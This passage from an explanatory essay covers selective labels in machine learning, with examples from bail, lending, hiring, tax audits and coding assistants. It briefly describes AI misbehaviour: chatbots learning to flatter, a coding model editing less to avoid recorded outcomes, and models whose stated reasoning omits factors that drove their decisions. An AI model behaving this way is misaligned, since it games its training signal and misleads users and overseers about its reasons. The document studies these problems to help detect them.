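| Task | Requests | Outcome recorded | Success, recorded cases | Possible success, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 1,000 | 900 | 80% | 72% to 82% |
| Large redesign | 1,000 | 500 | 80% | 40% to 90% |

The last column shows the lowest and highest possible success rates, which assume that every unrecorded case failed or that every one succeeded. For redesigns, the records are compatible with almost any success rate, even though the assistant looks equally reliable at both tasks.

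For an outcome-trained language model, useful breakdowns include task type, the user's language and the model version. The developer should also record why each outcome is missing, because a user closing the window is a different problem from the model asking a question instead of editing. A fall in coverage just after an update suggests that training has favoured answers that leave no outcome. Cursor discovered in much this way that Composer was editing less.

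Labels can be biased even when coverage is equal across groups. If a lender approves half of one group by lottery and half of another after careful interviews, both groups have 50% coverage, but only the second group's repayment rate is inflated. Unequal coverage can also be harmless if chance alone decides which outcomes go unrecorded. Coverage also doesn't measure how well a proxy matches the true outcome, so a chatbot with a rating for every answer could still learn to flatter.

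### Checking a sample against a second measure

A developer can find a bad proxy only by measuring the same outcome in another way, at least for a sample. Suppose users keep 80% of a coding assistant's edits to websites and 80% of its edits to spreadsheet scripts. Expert reviewers check 100 random edits of each kind, without knowing which ones users kept, and find that 78 of the website edits and 55 of the spreadsheet edits are correct. The "kept" label overstates quality by two points for websites and 25 for spreadsheets. The margins of error are about eight points for websites and ten for spreadsheets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

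This works if the second measure doesn't share the first one's errors. Bug reports over the following month can share the errors of kept edits, because a script that nobody tests produces few bug reports and few rejected edits. Both measures would then make the script look better than it is. For a forecaster trained on news, a person could look up a sample of outcomes in official records, including outcomes for questions that the automated resolver had discarded.

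Expert review is expensive, so developers often use a language-model judge, a model prompted to grade or compare answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found a serious weakness in such judges. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, in one case changing a command to delete inactive users into one to delete all users. Another model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without.

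The researchers took the cases where only the revision with the complaint had fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 80.9% of 574 cases when a small model, Qwen3-8B, had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% of 205 cases when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had written them. With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash.

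The real-conversation results are less reliable than the planted-error results. A model decided which revisions counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On the planted errors, the kappa was 0.81. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% doesn't mean that it preferred the faulty answer in the other 66% of cases. The planted-error results alone are a serious problem for anyone planning to use a judge as an independent check.

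The weakness is greatest on errors where user feedback helps most. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases involving errors it could fix unaided, but in 72.2% of cases involving errors it could fix only with the complaint. A developer who compared users' complaints with such a judge's verdicts might therefore discard the most informative complaints as noise.

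A model can judge more accurately when it has outside evidence. The model that decided whether planted errors had been fixed was given feedback explaining the solution, and its decisions agreed well with people's. But a judge that relies on the user's complaint is not independent of the user. It could confirm that a revision did what the user asked without detecting that the user had asked for flattery.

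### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people decide similar cases, the differences between their decisions provide some information about the missing outcomes. In an earlier example, a loan officer interviewed 100 applicants with identical files and approved 50, of whom 45 repaid. Suppose a more lenient colleague interviews another 100 applicants with the same file, assigned at random, and approves 75, of whom 60 repay.

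The repayment rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. If the outcomes were missing at random, it would have stayed the same (apart from chance), because the files are identical. So at least one officer is using something that isn't in the file. The lender can notice this only if it records who made each decision.

The second officer's decisions also narrow the range of possible answers. The first officer's decisions were compatible with anything from 45 to 95 repayers per 100 applicants, and the second officer's are compatible with 60 to 85. The lender could get a single figure by extending the trend. Repayment fell by ten points as approvals rose from 50% to 75%, so a straight line reaches 70% when everyone is approved. That is the true rate in this example, but real trends may not be straight.

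Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when such data give an exact answer. Their formula, for people with the same file, is

P(Y* = 1) = Cov(DY, Z)/Cov(D, Z),

where Z identifies the decision-maker and an unapproved case contributes zero to DY. With two officers, this is the number of extra repaid loans divided by the number of extra loans, or 15/25. The result is 60%, which is wrong. The formula is right only if a person's chance of repaying is unrelated to how much the choice of officer affects that person's chance of approval. Here the extra loans went to middling applicants, whom the strict officer had turned down. Chen and colleagues regard this condition as too strong for many uses, and also derive bounds that don't need it.

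Neither approach reveals much about applicants whom every officer refuses. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using this agreement among experts to fill in some missing labels, or to check whether a model trained on the recorded labels is likely to be unreliable. Filling in labels this way assumes that the experts' shared judgement is correct, so it is poorly suited to finding out whether they share a bias.

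### Contraction and the New York bail records

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a simpler comparison, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It tests whether a model would make better decisions than people do, without guessing any missing outcomes.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. The model ranks those 90 by risk and detains the 20 riskiest, including nine of the 18 who fail to return. That leaves 70 released defendants and nine failures. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants and has 13 failures, so the model does better at the same release rate. Every outcome in this comparison was observed, because the lenient judge released all 70 defendants whom the model would release.

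Contraction can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. It also gives the model an advantage, because the lenient judge had already detained ten people. If the judge noticed danger signs that aren't in the model's data, the model alone might have released some of those ten. The nine failures therefore reflect the decisions of both the judge and the model.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to bail decisions in a 2018 study. Chen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing repeat offending, and they call contraction a heuristic. D'Amour credits later work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving such heuristics for selective labels.

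A judge's private information could make the model look worse in practice than on paper, but in at least one bail setting that information was of little use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Leniency comparisons can also measure unequal treatment. In New York City, judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines how much of this gap would remain between defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested.

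To answer, they needed the average risk in each group, including people the judges had detained. If one judge had released almost everyone, they could have measured it directly from that judge's cases. No judge had, so they extended the trend from the more lenient judges, as in the loan example. They concluded that 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, reflected a gap between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Comparing only defendants with similar charges and criminal histories would have reduced that figure by 0.7 points, because part of the disparity comes through those factors.

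The same method works on an algorithm's recommendations. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) trained a model on the outcomes of released defendants, without giving it anyone's race, and applied it to 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges. When the model released 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released, it recommended release for white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than for Black defendants of equal risk.

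Most of that gap was among people who would go on to miss court or be rearrested. The published estimates imply that the model would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group (0.226/0.346) and 49% of the Black defendants (0.213/0.436). Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate of the overall gap by 1.2 points, so selective labels would have hidden a fairly small part of it in this case.

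A follow-up, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), used the same random assignment of judges to correct the algorithm. The corrected versions eliminated the measured discrimination and were more accurate.

All these results treat a rearrest as real misconduct. Comparing lenient and strict judges helps with outcomes that a judge's decision hid, but it can't correct for bias in rearrest as a proxy for misconduct.

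### Random assignment of model versions

A developer could assign requests to model versions at random, much as courts assign cases to judges. Suppose a cautious version of a coding assistant edits code in 60 of 100 requests and succeeds in 51. A bolder version edits code in 90 of 100 similar requests and succeeds in 66. The cautious version has the better success rate, 85% against 73%. But the bolder version's 30 extra edits produced 15 extra successes, which suggests that about half of the edits the cautious version did not make would have worked.

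Changing the model version may also change the code it writes, a complication that courts mostly don't have, because changing the judge leaves the defendant the same. If the bolder version also writes worse code, the difference between versions combines the effects of boldness and code quality. It is safer to use a single model and vary only how confident it must be before it acts. For Cursor's Tab, some randomly chosen programmers could see suggestions with an estimated 15% chance of acceptance, while others see only those above 25%.

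Arnold and colleagues' method requires that decision-makers be assigned effectively at random and that the outcome be measurable for some of the cases they select. Their examples of decision-makers are judges, police officers, employers, benefits examiners and medical providers. Cursor's A/B tests of Composer come close to meeting both requirements, but they do not amount to a trial of the method, because Cursor reported only averages and did not mention using differences between versions to estimate the outcomes of edits that Composer had avoided.

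For a news forecaster, the resolver is the equivalent of the judge, because it decides which questions get an outcome. In the earlier example, the resolver confirmed 27 events that happened and 42 that didn't, so 39% of the answers were "yes". Suppose a less strict resolver confirms 29 and 63, which lowers the share to 32%. That drop would suggest that the questions the first resolver discarded were mostly "no". Random assignment isn't needed here, since both resolvers can process every question, but the developer would have to check that the less strict resolver isn't simply making more mistakes.

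### Why average outcomes mislead

Leniency comparisons need many decision-makers. The economist Gary Becker proposed a popular alternative, which compares the success rates of decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may have approved only exceptionally safe minority applicants. In police searches, by contrast, a lower rate of finding contraband on minorities is the warning sign, as in the earlier stop-and-frisk example.

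These averages can point to discrimination where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%, because the average depends on how far above the threshold people are, as well as on the threshold itself.

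Adding the search rate doesn't always help. In another of their examples, the same observed figures fit two opposite explanations.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Suspicion needed, explanation 1 | 30% | 35% |
| Suspicion needed, explanation 2 | 30% | 25% |

Officers search red drivers more often and find less, so red drivers seem to be the victims of bias on both observed measures. In the second explanation, though, officers need less suspicion to search a blue driver. Guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart, so officers can rule out more of the innocent ones and are right more often about those they search.

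Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test that estimates the decision threshold and the distribution of risk in each group. It assumes that the distribution belongs to a particular family of curves and that differences between races and between police departments combine in a simple way. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the plain outcome test could give misleading results in real data too.

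Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about the simple measures. They prove that, under a common statistical assumption, the decision rate and the success rate can't both be wrong, so any conclusion that both support must be right. Both measures are wrong in the second explanation of the red and blue drivers, so the assumption must rule that case out. Gaebler and Goel report that the assumption holds approximately in lending, education and criminal justice, and that moderate violations do little to make the test less reliable. They applied the test, which combines both measures, to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread racial discrimination.

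A more direct approach looks only at marginal cases, the people for whom the decision almost went the other way. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) explains how this works in courts. If judges are unbiased, marginal white and marginal Black defendants should have the same rate of misconduct, but if judges are biased against Black defendants, the rate will be higher among marginal white defendants.

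Random assignment helps to identify the marginal applicants. In the loan example, these are the 25 whom only the lenient officer would approve, and 60% of them repay. If the same subtraction gave 80% for another group, the officers would be holding that group to a higher standard.

The subtraction fails if the officers differ in more than leniency. Suppose the lenient officer approves 70 of the 100 applicants at random, so that 49 repay. The strict officer still approves 50, of whom 45 repay. The 20 extra loans appear to have a repayment rate of 4/20, or 20%, but applicants whom only the lenient officer approves actually repay half the time. The error arises because the lenient officer also refuses some good applicants whom the strict officer approves. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses this kind of failure for judges who interpret evidence differently. The method in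 the New York study doesn't require judges to differ only in leniency, but it does depend on extending the trend correctly.

Marginal tests can also pass a system that treats equally safe people differently. If a judge applies the same risk threshold to everyone but uses race as an accurate predictor of average risk, the marginal defendants in each group will be equally risky. Yet a Black defendant who would have behaved well may still have a lower chance of release than a white defendant who would also have behaved well. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both this use of race to predict risk and racial bias in New York, so a marginal test alone would have missed part of the gap.

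For Tab, the marginal cases are suggestions just above the display cut-off. If beginners accept 40% of these and experienced programmers accept 25%, Tab is holding back suggestions that beginners would have accepted. Comparing acceptance across all suggestions wouldn't show this, because beginners may ask for easier code. But even the marginal comparison assumes that accepted suggestions are good, and beginners may accept more of them because they don't notice the mistakes.

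### Changing one detail in the text

With a language model, a tester can also easily write two versions of an input that differ in one detail, such as the name on a résumé, and compare the outputs. The tester doesn't need outcome data and only has to assume that the detail shouldn't matter and that nothing else has changed.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

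Across 24,024 pairs of applicants, GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these gaps remained significant after a correction for testing so many models. The other six showed smaller gaps or none. The gender gap also reversed, from favouring men in GPT-3.5-turbo to favouring women in most later models.

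The gap clearly varies between models, but the claim that it reversed between generations depends on a single older model. Gao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced patterns in its original training text and that later fine-tuning overcorrected them.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten models before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the advantage for women and Black applicants was about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled applicants had more than doubled. The models already leaned slightly towards Black applicants before fine-tuning, so the results give little support to the idea that the original training text favours White applicants. The untuned models also barely responded to qualifications, so some of the increase may have come from the tuned models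 responding more strongly to everything in the profile.

This matters for label bias because the fine-tuning need not have involved any hiring outcomes. In the one model family whose fine-tuning data the researchers could inspect, they traced the worse results for disabled people partly to how rarely the safety examples discussed disability. Similarly, if a model trained on hiring records treats applicants differently by name, it could have done so before that training.

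A developer also cannot rely on the model's own explanation to reveal the gap. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for details that affect models' decisions but that the models rarely cite as reasons. One language model proposes details that might matter, and software then creates paired inputs with and without each one. The system flags a detail if it shifts decisions significantly and the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

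Across seven models and three tasks, the system found preferences for female applicants and for Black-sounding names that the models did not mention, mostly of three to five percentage points. It also found preferences nobody had specified in advance, including one model's preference for applicants who spoke Spanish. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it reasoned that the debts were decisive in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or not. A preference for Spanish speakers, for example, could be reasonable in some jobs.

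A gap in such a test shows that the output depends on the detail, but not that biased labels caused the dependence. Finding no gap doesn't show that the labels are unbiased either. By the formula from Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment, raising men's training scores by about 0.35 points and lowering women's by the same amount would have eliminated the 0.64-point gap against men. The New York bail algorithm would also have shown no gap when a defendant's race was changed on file, because it never received race. Yet it treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently.

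To run the test on an outcome-trained model, a developer should change only details that don't affect the right answer. In a question about an election, the developer could change the name of the newspaper that reported the story, which probably doesn't affect the true probability, but not the country, which does. For a chatbot, the detail could be a hint in the user's profile that they are easily convinced, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

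The developer should run the same pairs before and after outcome training. A gap that appears only afterwards must have come from that training, though possibly from the choice of cases rather than their labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, the developer can train two copies of the model on identical cases, one with the recorded labels and one with labels corrected by expert review. Any consistent difference between the copies' gaps comes from the labels. If corrected labels aren't available, the developer can add a known bias to the recorded ones, as Isley and colleagues did, and measure how much the gap changes.

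## Collecting missing outcomes by deliberate exploration

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers reveals little about applicants whom everyone refuses. To learn how those applicants would turn out, someone has to accept a few of them. This is called exploration, which means deliberately choosing some uncertain cases or actions to learn their outcomes.

When decisions always follow a model's best estimate, exploration happens only by accident. Suppose a lender earns $20 on each repaid loan and loses $80 on each default, so it needs 80% of borrowers to repay to break even. It has never lent to a certain group, and thinks the group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. Its best estimate is 75%, so it refuses the whole group, and a year later it refuses them again because it has no new data.

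Lending to 100 of them as a test would lose $500 on average, but it would almost certainly show which rate is right. If the rate is 90%, the next 1,000 loans would earn $10,000. That has a 50% chance, so the test is worth $5,000 on average and costs $500.

Wei worked out the best policy for a group of applicants whom the lender can't tell apart. The policy starts lenient and gets stricter as repayment records accumulate. A lender that values early profits more than later ones may eventually stop lending to the group for good, but one that cares only about its long-run average profit should always give the group some chance of approval.

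### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The simplest way to explore is to pick some cases at random. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule instead adds a measure of uncertainty to each estimate and picks the case with the highest total.

Suppose an employer has two applicants for one interview slot. Its model estimates the first applicant's chance of success at 0.30, with an uncertainty of only 0.02 because it has data on many similar people. It estimates the second applicant's chance at 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.10. Going by the estimates alone, the employer would interview the first applicant, but the UCB rule adds the uncertainty to each estimate and chooses the second, whose total is 0.37 compared with 0.32 for the first.

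If people like the second applicant keep failing, their estimate might fall to 0.20 and their uncertainty to 0.03, for a total of 0.23. The rule then goes back to selecting people like the first. If they do well, the employer has found good candidates whom its old model would have kept rejecting.

### Exploration in hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

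The researchers trained a standard model on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed from its 2016 and 2017 applicants. The label was 1 if the person received and accepted an offer. The researchers left out applicants who were not interviewed, whereas the hybrid label discussed earlier counts them as failures. The model then chose whom to interview from 39,947 later applications, and the researchers retrained it after every 100 applications.

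The exploring model began with the same estimates but added a bonus of 1.96 × B, where B measures how unusual an applicant's file is compared with the training data. For a file with a single yes-or-no trait, the formula reduces to

B = |x − x̄| / √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²),

where x is 1 for an applicant with the trait and 0 otherwise, x̄ is the average of x in the training data, and the sum runs over everyone in that data. If 20 of 1,000 past interviewees had the trait, the bonus is about 0.43 for applicants who have it and 0.01 for those who don't. After interviews with another 180 people who have the trait, the bonus for having it falls to about 0.13. The real files covered education, work history, race, gender and more.

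| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, so they made up a larger share of the exploring model's choices than of the applicant pool. Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did.

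The models picked some people the company had never interviewed, and Li and colleagues dealt with these people's unseen outcomes in three ways.

They first looked only at people the company had interviewed, and compared the standard model's ranking with one that imitated the recruiters' preferences. Where the two disagreed, the company had hired 17% to 20% of the people the standard model favoured and 5% to 8% of those the other ranking favoured.

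The method behind the table's estimates covers all applicants. It assumes that people with similar files would have done equally well, and gives extra weight to interviewees who resemble the model's picks but whom recruiters seldom chose. The estimates would be wrong if recruiters had noticed something outside the file, but they never met the applicants at this stage and saw largely the same information as the researchers.

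The last method used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. If recruiters had useful private information, the strict ones' picks should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. Among applicants whom only a lenient recruiter would have interviewed, the company more often hired those who scored high on either model. High scorers on the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

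The three methods agree, which is good evidence that both models chose better than the recruiters. The evidence for exploration itself is weaker, because the company never ran the exploring model. If the model selected 50 theatre majors for interviews but recruiters had interviewed only five, it could learn from only those five. Li and colleagues saw no sign of either model learning over the 16 months. The exploring model adapted faster only in simulations where one group's quality changed sharply.

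The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the increase in Black and Hispanic interviewees would last only if the company kept hiring enough of them. The increase did not fade during the 16 months. Part of it depended on the model knowing each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender. When the researchers removed that information, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%.

Another limit is that "hired" is the company's own judgement. If its interviewers unfairly mark down some groups, interviewing more people from those groups produces more labels with the same bias. Performance ratings might have been a check, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a rating. In that small group, the models tended to give higher scores to people who later performed well, but the recruiters did not tend to prefer those people.

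### Random tax audits in the United States

Most Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits target returns that look wrong. The agency's long-running National Research Program also audits a random sample, checking each return almost line by line, which gives the IRS outcomes for returns it didn't select on suspicion.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used these audits to study a racial gap in audit rates. From 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

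The researchers could find the gap by counting audits, but to explain it they needed to know what audits of other people would have found. Nearly 72,000 random audits provided that information. The researchers focused on people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because the gap was large even within this group.

The team used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Black claimants faced more audits than others when the aim was to find wrongly claimed credits, which is close to the IRS's stated aim, but fewer when the aim was to find as much unpaid tax as possible. The largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. The IRS's choice of label therefore explains much of the gap.

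Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) proposed a single system to find unpaid tax and estimate how much taxpayers underpay overall, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It then repeatedly draws a group, favouring those with high predictions, and picks a random return from it. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so the IRS can correct its estimate for the uneven selection.

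Suppose 100 risky-looking returns understate tax by $5,000 on average and 900 others by $500, so the overall average is $950. If the IRS audits 40 of the risky returns and 18 of the others, the average among audited returns is about $3,600. Dividing each audited return's understatement by its chance of an audit (40% or 2%) and adding the results gives $200,000/0.4 + $9,000/0.02, or $950,000. Dividing that by all 1,000 returns gives the true average of $950.

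Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in estimated average | Spread of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
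| Highest predictions, plus 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in tax found between the first four methods are within the margin of error, so a model that never deliberately explored did as well as any. One reason may be that tax returns vary so much that even the model's top picks included many kinds of case. Every method also started with two years of random audits. In these data, exploration mainly improved the estimate for the whole population.

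Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all the bias from that estimate but made it much noisier, because each audited low-risk return represents many others. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 31%, compared with about 10% for the method that makes 10% of its picks at random. Henderson and colleagues still prefer it because government guidelines call for statistically valid estimates. Averaging over several years also shrinks random errors but may not reduce a bias.

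The UCB rule audited more high earners than the model that selected only the highest predicted underpayments, but it did not find more unpaid tax. High earners' underpayments are hard to predict, and the rule treated this noise as uncertainty that more data would reduce, when more audits would not have reduced it.

The random programme has also shrunk. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives the sample size as about 14,200 returns for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS chose 2,500 of those 4,000 for their likely yield, so only 1,500 came from a sample in which every return had a chance of selection. Cutting the sample from 14,200 returns to 1,500 roughly triples the sampling error if nothing else changes. Sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which would make the analysis by Elzayn and colleagues harder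 to repeat.

Random audits give every tax return a chance of being labeled, but the labels are incomplete because examiners miss some unpaid tax. To allow for this, the IRS raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to GAO.

### Who pays for exploration

Monedo's random lending led to about 530 more bad loans than if it had approved the same number of applicants by score. A default can also harm the borrower by damaging their credit record.

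Much of the burden of exploratory tax audits falls on the people audited. Choosing all 600 audits at random, instead of choosing the highest predictions, would mean about 100 more audits a year of people who owed less than $200. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for.

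In hiring, exploration gives applicants interviews they wanted, and the employer pays for the interviews that don't lead to a hire. If the five-percentage-point gap between the two models' hiring rates is real, exploring would have meant about 114 fewer hires over 2,275 interviews.

Whether people consent to exploration depends on the setting. Loan applicants have asked for the loan that exploration might give them, but they may take approval as a sign that they can afford the repayments. A lender should therefore tell them if it approved them at random. People don't ask for audits or police searches, and they can't easily refuse them. If a court released defendants at random, the risk would fall partly on possible victims, who would have no say.

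A lender can reduce the harm by keeping exploratory loans small and offering them only to applicants just below its cut-off, but it then learns nothing about applicants further down.

### Why varied wording is not enough

Language models already make random choices, because they usually draw each word from a range of likely ones. A developer can raise a setting called temperature to make unlikely words more common. The answers then vary more in wording, but they may all recommend the same action.

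If a user asks a coding assistant to speed up a slow database search, sixteen sampled answers might use different variable names and comments but all add the same index. The assistant's developer would not learn whether rewriting the search or asking the user a question first would have worked better. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal representations to guide exploration, which could make the answers differ more in substance, although a live user would still act on only one of them.

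Exact wording is also a poor unit for recording probabilities. If a model gives each of 200 words a 90% chance, the chance of the whole answer is less than one in a billion. Developers therefore need to record probabilities for a short list of broader actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used eight actions for a health coach, combining four tool choices (search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool) with two reply styles (concise or detailed).

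### Randomising a small share of requests

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its coding assistant should edit the code or ask a question when the assistant is unsure. The assistant would normally edit. For a random 10% of these requests, the software instead chooses between the two with equal probability, so the overall chance is 95% for an edit and 5% for a question.

The software should record this probability when it makes the choice. Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct their coach's probabilities afterwards, and their estimates for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that developers using another company's model often can't get the probabilities of its responses. Developers can avoid this problem by making the random choice in their own software.

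The developer also has to keep every randomised request in the log, including those that get no reaction. Otherwise the log could have the same gap as Cursor's. Randomising whole conversations is usually better than randomising single messages, because an early question can affect whether a later edit succeeds.

The share of requests used for exploration can be small if there is enough traffic. One percent of a million requests is 10,000, or 5,000 for each of two actions, which is enough to measure each action's success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A type of task that makes up only 1% of requests would have 50 outcomes per action and a margin of about 14 points. Rare tasks therefore need a larger share or a longer test.

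A UCB rule would focus the test on uncertain cases, but it needs a good measure of uncertainty. A language model could state the same 27% chance of success whether it had seen ten similar cases or ten thousand.

Usage logs can mislead when users choose their own model, because people who like short answers may pick a terse model and rate it highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) offers a way to get more from a small experiment that assigns models at random, by combining it with a replay in which each model answers stored prompts. The replay shows what each model would have written, and the experiment provides data on how users judge such answers. The proof covers single replies, not long conversations in which each answer depends on the last.

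Exploration does little harm when people can ignore a bad result. Cursor describes a 2022 analysis that found GitHub's Copilot, another coding assistant, hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Showing a few of these at random would test whether the scores were right, though it would distract users somewhat. Varying ad text, as Meta did in its live test of AdLlama, also does little harm as long as every version is truthful.

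Letting chance decide whether a model changes a patient's drug dose or files a document in court would be unacceptable, because the harm could be permanent and the person affected may not know about the experiment. A developer can instead have a doctor or lawyer check a random sample of the model's drafts. Like a random tax audit, this reveals the quality of cases that would otherwise go unchecked. It adds no risk for the patient or client, but it can't show how the actions the model rejected would have turned out.

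### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most recent experiments have explored in settings where a mistake harmed nobody. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) adapted small language models that choose from a list of options. A starting model made the choices, giving 90% of the weight to its own probabilities and 10% to a uniform random choice. The log recorded each choice's probability and whether the choice was right, but it didn't include the correct answer when the choice was wrong.

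Yuan trained two models on a set of banking questions, one on both successes and failures and the other on successes only, which Yuan describes as common practice. After 5,000 logged choices, the model trained on both was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the other, and only 1.5 points less accurate than a model trained with every correct answer.

The random choices added information that the starting model's top choices would not have provided. Of the 2,593 recorded failures, 1,514 were on options other than the model's top choice. But Yuan used only one logging method for each dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 10% of random choices improved the final model. The feedback was also simulated from known answers, which avoids the problem of users who don't respond.

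*No One Size Fits All* (2026) uses exploration to decide how to rewrite a question before GPT-4o answers it. On one multiple-choice test, a UCB rule that used each question's features scored 88.8%, about eight points above GPT-4o without the method. A rule that ignored those features scored 88.7%, so nearly all the gain came from finding rewrites that worked well across questions. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) uses a similar approach to choose which language model should answer, and the reward is whether the user was satisfied.

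Ozolcer and Bae's health coach had only seven real users, all of whom had consented. From 280 rated replies, the researchers estimated that always using a tool would give a higher average reward than never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, they estimated that it would lower both satisfaction and the objective score. The researchers divided the seven users into four types, so the estimate for any one type is very uncertain. Still, a developer who tracked only the average during a randomised test could miss this kind of harm.

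The researchers tried exploration only on simulated users. They rewarded the coach for learning the user's type during the first two turns, and the share of conversations that reached their goal rose from 93.5% to as much as 97%. The coach correctly identified the user's type in less than 8% of runs, with or without the reward, so better knowledge of the user probably doesn't explain the gain.

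## Reweighting recorded outcomes and estimating missing ones

Exploration supplies outcomes for future cases, but it can't fill gaps in the records a developer already has. The two main ways to handle those gaps are to give more weight to recorded outcomes of a kind that often goes missing, and to estimate the missing outcomes and add them to the data.

### How inverse-propensity weighting works

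Suppose a coding assistant receives 600 requests for small fixes and 400 for redesigns. It succeeds at 90% of the fixes and 40% of the redesigns. Users record an outcome for 90% of the fixes but only 30% of the redesigns, and within each type the requests with recorded outcomes are a random sample.

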